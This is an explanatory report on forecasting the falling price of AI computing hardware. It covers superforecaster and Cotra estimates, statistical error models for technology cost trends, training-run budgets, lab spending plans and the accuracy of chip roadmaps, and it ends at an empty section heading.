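In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered forecasting questions related to catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Just over thirty superforecasters forecast the lowest price of a given computing speed on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

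Hadshar converted the teams' median answers into Cotra's units. A dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, and the price of compute would then halve every 4.1 years until 2050. That is a tenfold fall every 13.6 years, in the middle of the range AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017. Some teams argued that the price decline had slowed since 2010, and some mentioned physical limits and the risk of a war over Taiwan.

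Part of the gap between the superforecasters and Cotra arose because the superforecasters were asked about retail prices at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference in starting level.

Outdated data also contributed. The question's description referred to a Wikipedia article that left out the newest AI hardware. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data and that many had relied only on this article. It also said that most had predicted future prices higher than those already achieved.

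A wrong starting level can also distort the slope. Hadshar inferred the 4.1-year halving time from the answers for 2024 and 2050. Replacing the 2024 answer with Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸ and keeping the 2050 answer would give a halving time of about 6.7 years.

These inputs matter for AI timelines. In her 2020 report, Cotra's median date for transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world economy) was 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives about 2090. Slower growth in spending accounts for the largest part of the delay, and the slower fall in prices accounts for much of the rest.

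### How the forecasts fared

Hadshar compared both starting levels with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and concluded that both were already too low. Cotra's was therefore bound to prove more accurate. Epoch AI's estimate was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

That verdict depends on how one converts a chip's speed into operations per dollar. The earlier figure for an H100, 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar over two years at 35% utilisation, is close to the superforecasters' and less than a quarter of Cotra's. If the same chip ran for five years at peak speed, it would provide about 6 × 10¹⁸, more than either forecast. Epoch AI's interactive timelines model used about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023, below both. Unless one fixes the chip's working life, utilisation and type of buyer, it is hard to say who forecast the level better.

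Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* assesses Cotra's forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were both "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year, compared with about 200% in Epoch AI's data.

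*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be Crox's original post, estimates that hardware becomes 35 to 60% more cost-effective each year. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is equivalent to 32% a year, so her rate was slightly low. The post uses 35% in its scenarios and notes that Epoch AI's figure is sensitive to the exact years measured.

The comparison in Astral Codex Ten covers only yearly growth, so it leaves out the tenfold correction to Cotra's starting level. For the price of compute, the error in the starting level mattered more. If the true growth rate was 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's 2026 series, a forecast using her 32% would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after five years. The error from the growth rate would take about 18 years to match the error in the starting level.

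The assumed halving time matters more over longer periods. Cotra's corrected starting level was about five times the superforecasters'. By 2050 her forecast would be nearly 70 times theirs if her ceiling had not yet taken effect, and most of that gap would come from the different halving times. But for a forecast of five or ten years, it is more useful to find out what the intended buyer pays today and what utilisation they achieve than to refine the growth rate by a few percentage points.

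## How uncertainty grows with the forecast's horizon

Even a forecaster who knows today's price exactly and extrapolates from a sensible period will make some error, and the error tends to grow with each year ahead. The best evidence on how fast it grows comes from hindcasting, in which a researcher uses only the price data before some past date to forecast the years after it, then compares the forecast with what happened.

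### Six rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting rules on yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted the rules to the data available by then and forecast costs in the later years.

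One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (all the units ever made) doubles. The other four were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based only on the current year's production, and two rules that each combined two of these factors.

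Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between the remaining rules. Choosing a better rule therefore helps a forecaster little compared with knowing how erratic the particular technology's price is.

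In a study of 62 products, the square root of the absolute error in log cost began at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. If the logarithms are base 10, as in the study's charts, a typical forecast was wrong by 20 to 30% after five years and by a factor of about three after twenty. Many forecasts did worse, and most of the products have steadier prices than computer hardware.

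### The random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through each record, which amounts to assuming that a price above the line will soon return to it. Recent solar electricity prices had been above the line, so the forecast for solar drops sharply in its first year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

log price next year = log price this year + μ + shock

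Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price, and is negative when prices fall. The shock is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*, the yearly volatility. If *K* is 0.2, then in about two years out of three the price ends the year within roughly 20% of what the drift alone would predict.

A price shock is permanent, so if this year's price turns out 20% higher than expected, the forecasts for all later years also rise by 20%. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest price rather than a fitted line, and applies the drift once for each year ahead.

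The estimate of μ is the average of the past yearly changes. The intermediate prices cancel when these changes are added up, so the estimate depends only on the first and last prices in the record. For Epoch AI's 2026 series, this gives a growth rate of 40% a year instead of the fitted 49%. A job that costs $100 million today would then cost $19 million in five years, compared with $14 million at the fitted rate.

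### The error formula

The random walk leads to a short formula for the error in the forecast log price:

variance = *K*² (τ + τ²/*m*)

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

The τ term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. Each adds *K*² to the variance, so τ years of them add *K*²τ.

The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast applies the same estimate every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, where the forecast covers as many years as the data. At longer horizons, error in the drift is the larger source of uncertainty.

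The table shows the results for an assumed *K* of 0.2 and ten years of data. A factor of 3 means the 95% band runs from a third of the forecast price to three times that price. The last column allows for correlated shocks, which are explained below.

| Years ahead | τ | τ²/*m* | 95% band, factor either way | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
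| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 21 | 59 |

For the $100 million job, the five-year forecast of $14 million has a range of about $5 million to $40 million. The direction is much more certain than the amount, because even the top of the range is well below today's cost. A slower trend would leave more doubt about the direction. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond's forecast gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

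The $14 million forecast is a median, and the average is higher because the price can exceed the forecast by more dollars than it can fall below it. With these inputs, the average is about 16% above the median after five years and 3.3 times the median after twenty.

### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data (*m* = 5) to make as many forecasts as possible, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

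Their explanation was that shocks are correlated: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year:

yearly change = μ + *v*ₜ + θ*v*ₜ₋₁

where *v*ₜ is the new shock in year *t*. Over long horizons, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63 the multiplier is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly all horizons.

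Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 because it reproduced the errors, but direct estimates from the individual price records averaged only about 0.25. Something else, such as drifts that change over time, may account for part of the extra error. Whatever the cause, the errors were that large, so a forecaster should probably use the wider band.

The assumed *K* of 0.2 also looks low for computing. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory. They found that faster-improving technologies generally have more volatile prices, and their straight-line fit implies a *K* of about 0.32 for a product improving as fast as Epoch AI's AI chips. Epoch AI's series has only two year-on-year gains, 23% and 91%. Their standard deviation in logs is about 0.31, but two gains are far too few for a proper estimate. With *K* at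 0.3, and before allowing for correlated shocks, the 95% band is a factor of 5 either way at five years and a factor of about 95 at twenty years.

### Why the interval for a slope is too narrow

When the random walk uses the series' actual length of two and three-quarter years, it gives a 90% band of about $4 million to $47 million for the cost of the $100 million job in five years, even with *K* at only 0.2. Compounding both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth, 36% to 66%, gives a range of $8 million to $22 million, which is too narrow to use as a forecast interval.

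An interval for the slope understates the forecast's uncertainty mainly because it covers only the average growth rate and leaves out future shocks. Someone who knew the long-run rate perfectly would still make forecast errors, because the τ term, which represents those shocks, remains however much data there is.

The slope is also less certain than it appears. Fitting a line and resampling the quarters treats the quarters' deviations from the line as independent. In a random walk, neighbouring quarters share nearly all their past shocks, so twelve quarters contain much less information than twelve independent observations. Epoch AI's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.06 in the yearly log growth rate, while a random walk with a *K* of 0.2 gives 0.12 for the same data.

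More years of data reduce this part of the error. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if the drift is constant. This favours a window longer than three years, as long as the older prices are for broadly the same kind of chip.

### When Wright's law gives a different answer

Wright's law makes the price depend on experience rather than on the calendar:

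price = *B* × (cumulative production)^−*w*

where *B* is a constant and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the price by 2^−*w*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *w* at 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM. Those values imply price falls of about 45% and 38% per doubling.

If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by a constant *g* each year, the logarithm of the price falls by *w* × *g* each year, and Wright's law becomes a time trend. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that production of almost all their technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Cumulative production is also smoother than yearly production, because one bad year hardly changes the total.

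Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law and the time trend usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better, but they had given it the true production figures for the forecast years. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which adds error that the comparison leaves out. For a forecast with no unusual change in sales, the time trend is simpler and about as accurate.

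The laws disagree when growth in production changes. Suppose that cumulative production of AI chips has doubled every year while performance per dollar grew 49% a year. Wright's law then attributes a 33% price fall to each doubling. The time trend puts the $100 million job at $14 million in five years whatever happens to sales. Under Wright's law the answer depends on them:

- If yearly sales stop growing and stay at their latest level, cumulative production rises only 3.5-fold in five years and the job costs about $49 million.
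- If cumulative production triples every year in a boom, the job costs about $4 million.

These are forecasts of the underlying price. In a boom, a shortage can push prices the other way for a while.

Their reliability depends on whether production causes the price to fall. Lower prices also lead people to buy more chips, which probably explains some of the correlation. *The Perils of the Learning Model*, a 2014 paper by William Nordhaus, addresses a related bias. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Nordhaus argued that estimates of *w* are too high when they ignore progress that would have happened anyway, and that realistic values are below 0.5. The transistor and DRAM estimates and the 0.58 implied by the example are all above 0.5. If *w* were smaller and some progress happened regardless of sales, both a slump and a boom would change prices less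 than in the example.

Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law did far better than a time trend. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents rather than units made, had not grown exponentially. Nagy and colleagues said that their database had too few cases of irregular production to distinguish Wright's law from a time trend.

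To apply Wright's law to AI chips, a forecaster has to decide whether "production" means the number of chips or their total computing capacity. Using capacity makes the argument somewhat circular, because capacity rises partly as the chips get better. The sales record is also short. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared versions of Wright's law for solar costs in different countries and rejected the one that estimates a separate exponent for each country. An exponent estimated from a few years of AI chip sales deserves similar suspicion.

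### Limits of the tests

The hindcasts cover technologies with years of data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years in a comparable unit, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample, taken from published examples, is probably strongly biased.

Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies because their full records showed no statistically significant fall in cost. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was among them. A forecaster would not have had the full record at the time of the forecast, so the tests are better evidence of how fast an improving technology will improve than of whether it will keep improving. Only four of the 53 remaining technologies are computer or electronic hardware, and none is a processor.

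The evidence is also weaker than the total of 6,391 forecasts makes it look, because the forecasts overlap heavily and only the longer records contribute to the results at 15 or 20 years.

Rare breaks in trend are even harder to test. Farmer and Lafond's records include several changes of trend, and the measured errors reflect them. But a break that occurs once a century on average has about a 69% chance of not appearing in a 37-year record, the length of their DRAM series, and a 90% chance of not appearing in a ten-year one. A steady record is therefore weak evidence about how likely such breaks are, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a new computing paradigm separately.

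Some past extrapolations in computing have missed by more than the formula's 95% band. The 1980 extrapolation from twenty years of data was off by a factor of nearly 700 in 2000, while the band is a factor of about 150 either way, even with *K* at 0.3 and correlated shocks. The 2011 extrapolation from a quarter century of data was off by a factor of about 10 in 2017, while the band is a factor of about 8.

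In both examples, growth moved to a new rate and stayed there for years, while the formula assumes constant drift. A twenty-year band calculated from the recent trend is therefore probably too narrow, even after correcting for correlated shocks. The examples can't show how often the band fails, because they are well known for their changes of pace.

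## From the price of compute to the total bill

Forecasters estimate future compute bills in two main ways. The first is to estimate how many operations a job needs, price them at the forecast rate and add the costs that don't come from chips. The second, which looks simpler, is to extrapolate the growth of past bills. This assumes that buyers will keep increasing their purchases at the same pace, so it is a forecast of budgets and demand as much as of hardware.

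Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the recent rise in spending on compute, even as compute gets cheaper, a "classic Jevons Paradox", in which people use more of a resource in total as it becomes more efficient. The same fall in price can raise or lower the total bill, depending on how much more compute buyers purchase. If the price of an operation falls by a third and buyers purchase twice as many operations, the bill rises by a third. If they purchase only 20% more, it falls by a fifth.

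### The parts of a training bill

The 2024 cost model of Cottier and colleagues covers 41 AI models released by the end of 2023, each in the top ten for training compute when it was released. The cost model multiplies the price of one accelerator by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, so a $10,000 chip requires about $20,200 of hardware, including the chip.

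The next step spreads the purchase over time, and here the price trend enters the model. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After one year, the hardware is worth 72% of its purchase price. The cost of a run is the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

cost per chip ≈ value at the start × years of use × 0.14 × ln 10

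If a three-month run starts one year after the purchase, the $20,200 of hardware is worth about $14,600 at the start and loses about $1,200 during the run. That loss is the run's hardware cost, and the purchase costs about 17 times as much, which is why the hardware for GPT-4 cost so much more than its training. Electricity is an additional cost, calculated from the chips' power draw, an allowance of 10 to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial electricity price.

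In this model, a run on hardware the developer already owns costs more when chip prices fall faster, because the hardware loses value sooner. The effect is small because older hardware is also worth less when the run starts. When Cottier and colleagues raised the rate of price decline from 0.14 to 0.18, their cost estimates rose by 10% on average.

On average, accelerators make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. Staff are also a large part of the cost of developing a model as a whole. Cottier and colleagues studied this full cost for four models, including GPT-4. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49% of it, including equity, while computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%.

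Forecasters should therefore not apply the chip trend to the whole bill, because staff don't get cheaper when chips do and the model leaves out data-centre buildings. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If server costs per operation fall in line with the 49% yearly gain, and the other 40% of the total falls only as fast as energy efficiency improves, computation becomes about 5.7 times cheaper in five years, compared with 7.3 times for the chips alone. A $100 million job would then cost $17 million instead of $14 million.

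### Billion-dollar training runs

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Later estimates of the growth rate are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give a rate equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, and Epoch AI now gives 3.5.

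Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, and their rate rises to about 2.9 times a year when models trained on those chips are excluded. The rest may come from one-time hardware gains. Training compute was growing four to five times a year, so a bill growing 2.4 times a year implies that a dollar bought 1.7 to 2.1 times as many operations as the year before. That is well above any 16-bit trend for chips, and tensor cores probably explain some of it. Anyone who extrapolated the 2.4 rate was also assuming another hardware gain of that kind.

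If the cost of the most expensive training run grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that developers would come close to that figure in 2024. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that by July 2026 the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. A tenfold rise from $40 million gives $400 million, below the roughly $700 million that growth of 2.4 times a year implies for that date. At 3.5 times a year, the record would have passed $1 billion in late 2025.

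The known record is therefore behind the projection, but by less than the error in a single estimate. Cottier and colleagues consider their figures for GPU-trained models accurate only to within a factor of three or four. Their method gave a training cost of $0.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, while the developers' logbook implies about $2 million. The record is also incomplete, because developers have released little information about the compute used for their newest models.

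A billion-dollar run may already have happened, depending on which costs the forecaster counts. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the H100 prices, two-year life and 35% utilisation used earlier, that run would cost about $600 million for the chips alone, or up to $1.1 billion with servers and networking.

The final run is also a shrinking part of what developers pay for. Before it, as Denain and Wu point out, they run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. A more recent estimate is that training accounts for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.9 billion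 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Even from a correct forecast of the most expensive run, an investor would learn little about the total bill.

### A check from supercomputers

Whole machines provide a check on the price trend. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3 times a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost per chip therefore rose about 19% a year (1.9 divided by 1.6).

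A gain of 1.3 times, or 30%, is somewhat below the 41 to 43% found for 16-bit chips. The gap makes sense because owners of leading machines buy the fastest chips, whose prices have risen most, and also pay for servers and networks. Rounding matters too, since the growth rates used to calculate the gain are given to one decimal place and are compatible with anything from 1.26 to 1.38 times. The check isn't fully independent because the study and several of the chip studies took their hardware data from Epoch AI.

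The same study projects that the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and perform 2 × 10²² operations per second. If price-performance instead grew 49% a year from the level of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, that machine would cost about $86 billion. It is hard to predict whether the buyer would save the difference, because a company that had planned to spend $200 billion might still spend it all on a machine more than twice as fast.

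### From a spending plan to a date

Some forecasters start from planned spending and use the price trend to work out how much compute it will buy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this to estimate when AI will be able to complete long software tasks. It uses a measure called the time horizon, devised by the AI testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

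Their model makes the time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows more slowly, both inputs slow down, and the horizon grows in proportion:

growth of time horizon = *c* × (growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar)

All growth rates here are logarithmic, and *c* comes from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues took future spending up to 2030 from OpenAI's projections, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

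On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the compute trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The price trend affects such a date much more once spending slows. The table shows how many years the time horizon would take to grow tenfold if *c* is 1, which is close to the value Whitfill and colleagues found for OpenAI. The spending rates are illustrative.

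| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Spending grows 2.5 times a year | Spending grows 20% a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 35% | 1.9 years | 4.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 49% | 1.8 years | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |

The choice between 20% and 49% moves the date by about four months during a spending boom, but by almost seven years if spending is flat, because cheaper chips are then the only source of growth.

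These figures assume that the price trend changes only in the future. If better data showed that chips had been improving at 49% all along, the forecaster would also have to raise their estimate of past compute growth. Each increase in compute would then explain less of the past progress, and the 4.0 years in the table would become about 4.3.

The assumption about algorithms is the most debatable part of the model. A slowdown in spending would matter less if AI systems could improve algorithms without much more compute, but Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a runaway process of that kind. The delay could also be longer than they estimate. They tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of models and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some flattening at the top. Allowing for the flattening increased the delay for week-long tasks from two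 years to seven.

### OpenAI's spending plans

The projection behind the 2033 date is already outdated. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that planned spending up to 2030 had risen to $750 billion by July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a total of $856 billion from an investor presentation that month.

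Large as they are, these plans assume that growth will slow. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI puts its commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much. If each total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows at a constant rate from $50 billion, the plans imply the following:

| Total to 2030 | Yearly growth after 2026 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
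| $600 billion | 45% | $220 billion |
| $750 billion | 57% | $300 billion |
| $856 billion | 65% | $370 billion |

If OpenAI instead kept tripling its bill every year, it would spend about $4 trillion in 2030. Even under the largest plan, with compute per dollar rising 49% a year, compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about fourfold for OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025. The higher totals would probably make Whitfill and colleagues' date earlier but wouldn't prevent the slowdown.

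### Why spending growth has to slow

A price series doesn't show how much money buyers have. An AI company can spend more than it earns for a while, but its revenue eventually has to cover the bill. Anthropic's revenue has recently been growing faster than its costs. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

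Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five biggest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. It reports that revenue grew 45% that quarter after more than doubling in the previous one, and argues that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) notes that some of these agreements require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use all the capacity. If demand disappoints, the bill could therefore stay high for years after Anthropic wants to cut it.

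Companies can postpone the limit that revenue puts on their spending by borrowing or raising new investment. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The large cloud companies are also running short of internal funds. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

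So far, lenders have been willing to fill such gaps. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an Anthropic expansion announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. For $30 billion of that debt, the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the supported debt but wanted 8.5% on a smaller, riskier portion without Broadcom's promise. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but the lenders are counting on future revenue from the expansion they are financing.

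The size of the economy sets a further limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can therefore outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

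Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, quadrupling compute each year requires spending to grow about 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, perhaps a sixth of current gross world product. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

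Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because new chips would add to those already installed and each year's money would buy better ones.

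## What hardware roadmaps add, and why they seldom set the estimate

Chip makers announce years in advance how fast their next products will be. Forecasters could use these roadmaps instead of a fitted growth rate, but few do, mainly because roadmaps give speeds and dates but not the prices that a cost forecast needs.

### What a company's plan contains

Nvidia publishes the most detailed product plan. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* describes the version that Nvidia presented at its GTC conference in 2026. It lists a new chip for each year to 2028:

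| Chip | Planned year | Speed with 4-bit numbers | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2026 | 50,000 trillion FLOP/s | 288 GB | none given |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 100,000 trillion FLOP/s | 1,000 GB | none given |
| Feynman | 2028 | none given | "custom", size not given | none given |

For comparison, the Blackwell B200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. The plan also covers processors, network switches and the racks that hold the chips.

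Nvidia's roadmap gives much less detail about later chips. For Feynman, the company has said little more than that it will use stacked chips and custom memory. The roadmap's end date also hasn't advanced every year. It was 2027 in the June 2024 version and 2028 a year later, but the 2026 version still ended in 2028.

AMD's plan is similar. In June 2025 it announced the MI400 series for 2026, with 432 GB of memory and 40,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, and an MI500 series for 2027. Google usually introduces its TPUs one generation at a time, so outsiders get months of notice instead of years. It announced the seventh generation, Ironwood, in April 2025 and made it generally available to cloud customers that November.

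### The industry's technical plan

From the late 1990s, semiconductor industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produced a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set targets about 15 years ahead for transistor size, clock speed, power and other measures. Its last edition came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE then started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), whose "More Moore" chapter covers the continued shrinking of transistors.

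The technical plan comes closer to stating a price than the company plans do. Around 2020, "More Moore" aimed for a new manufacturing generation every two to three years. In each generation, circuits would run at least 15% faster, and a shrunken version of the same chip would cost about 15% less to make. Together, these targets give 1.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.35 times as much speed per dollar of manufacturing cost. Spread over two to three years, that is a gain of 11 to 16% a year.

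That rate is far below the 41 to 43% a year that recent studies found for 16-bit speed per dollar. The targets describe transistors, so they leave out gains from using the same transistors better, such as tensor cores. They also describe the cost of making a chip, which can be a small part of what the buyer pays.

### How accurate roadmaps have been

The best-known failure is the ITRS's projection of clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. The 2001 edition projected about 11.5 gigahertz (GHz) for 2010. Intel's desktop processors of 2010 ran at under 4 GHz, and IBM's fastest mainframe processor ran at 5.2 GHz. The chips had become too hot to run faster, and Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. The 2005 edition of the ITRS still projected about 15 GHz for 2010.

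Extrapolation would have done worse than the roadmap, although this case is usually cited against roadmaps. Intel's fastest chips went from 33 MHz in 1990 to 2 GHz in 2001, or about 45% a year, and the same rate would have given nearly 60 GHz by 2010. The roadmap projected a slowdown, but too small a one. The advantage of the trend was that anyone who refitted it each year would have seen speeds level off by 2005.

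The error went the other way on transistor size. In 1994, the ITRS's American forerunner expected chips with 130-nanometre features to arrive in 2004, but Intel shipped them in 2001.

Company plans cover shorter periods and have been more accurate about dates. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and promised products later that year. A manufacturing flaw then forced it to change one of the masks used to print the chip, and the press reported a delay of about three months. Blackwell still accounted for a fifth of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

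Nvidia's Rubin chip arrived on schedule. King and Savov (2024), in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*, reported in June 2024 that Nvidia planned to release it in 2026, and Nvidia began shipping it in August 2026. Rubin sales reached nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

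Rubin's specifications held up less well. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* reports that Nvidia cut memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and the speed of the links between chips by 17%, while leaving the 4-bit speed unchanged. But Amir (2026) recounts in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the memory bandwidth target had started at 13 terabytes per second and risen twice, so the final chip still exceeds the original target by almost half.

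Other roadmap entries have changed more. In September 2025, Nvidia unveiled Rubin CPX, a chip for processing very long inputs, for delivery at the end of 2026. The chip was missing from the 2026 roadmap, but Schilling then reported in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that it would arrive in early 2027 with a different type of memory.

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra are changing before its release. Nvidia announced up to 1,000 GB of memory per GPU, but it has tested samples with 192 and 256 GB, less than the ordinary Rubin has, according to Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. The change is due to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a move from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA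 Stock Swings In Premarket* relays a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the rack meant to hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips has slipped from 2027 to 2028 because a central circuit board is hard to make.

Two or three chip generations are too few to calculate an error rate for roadmaps. Still, Nvidia has delivered its main chips within about three months of the announced date and at the announced headline speed. Its misses have been in memory, racks and secondary products, and these affect the cost of real jobs even though they don't appear in peak speed.

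### Testing the reasons for discounting them

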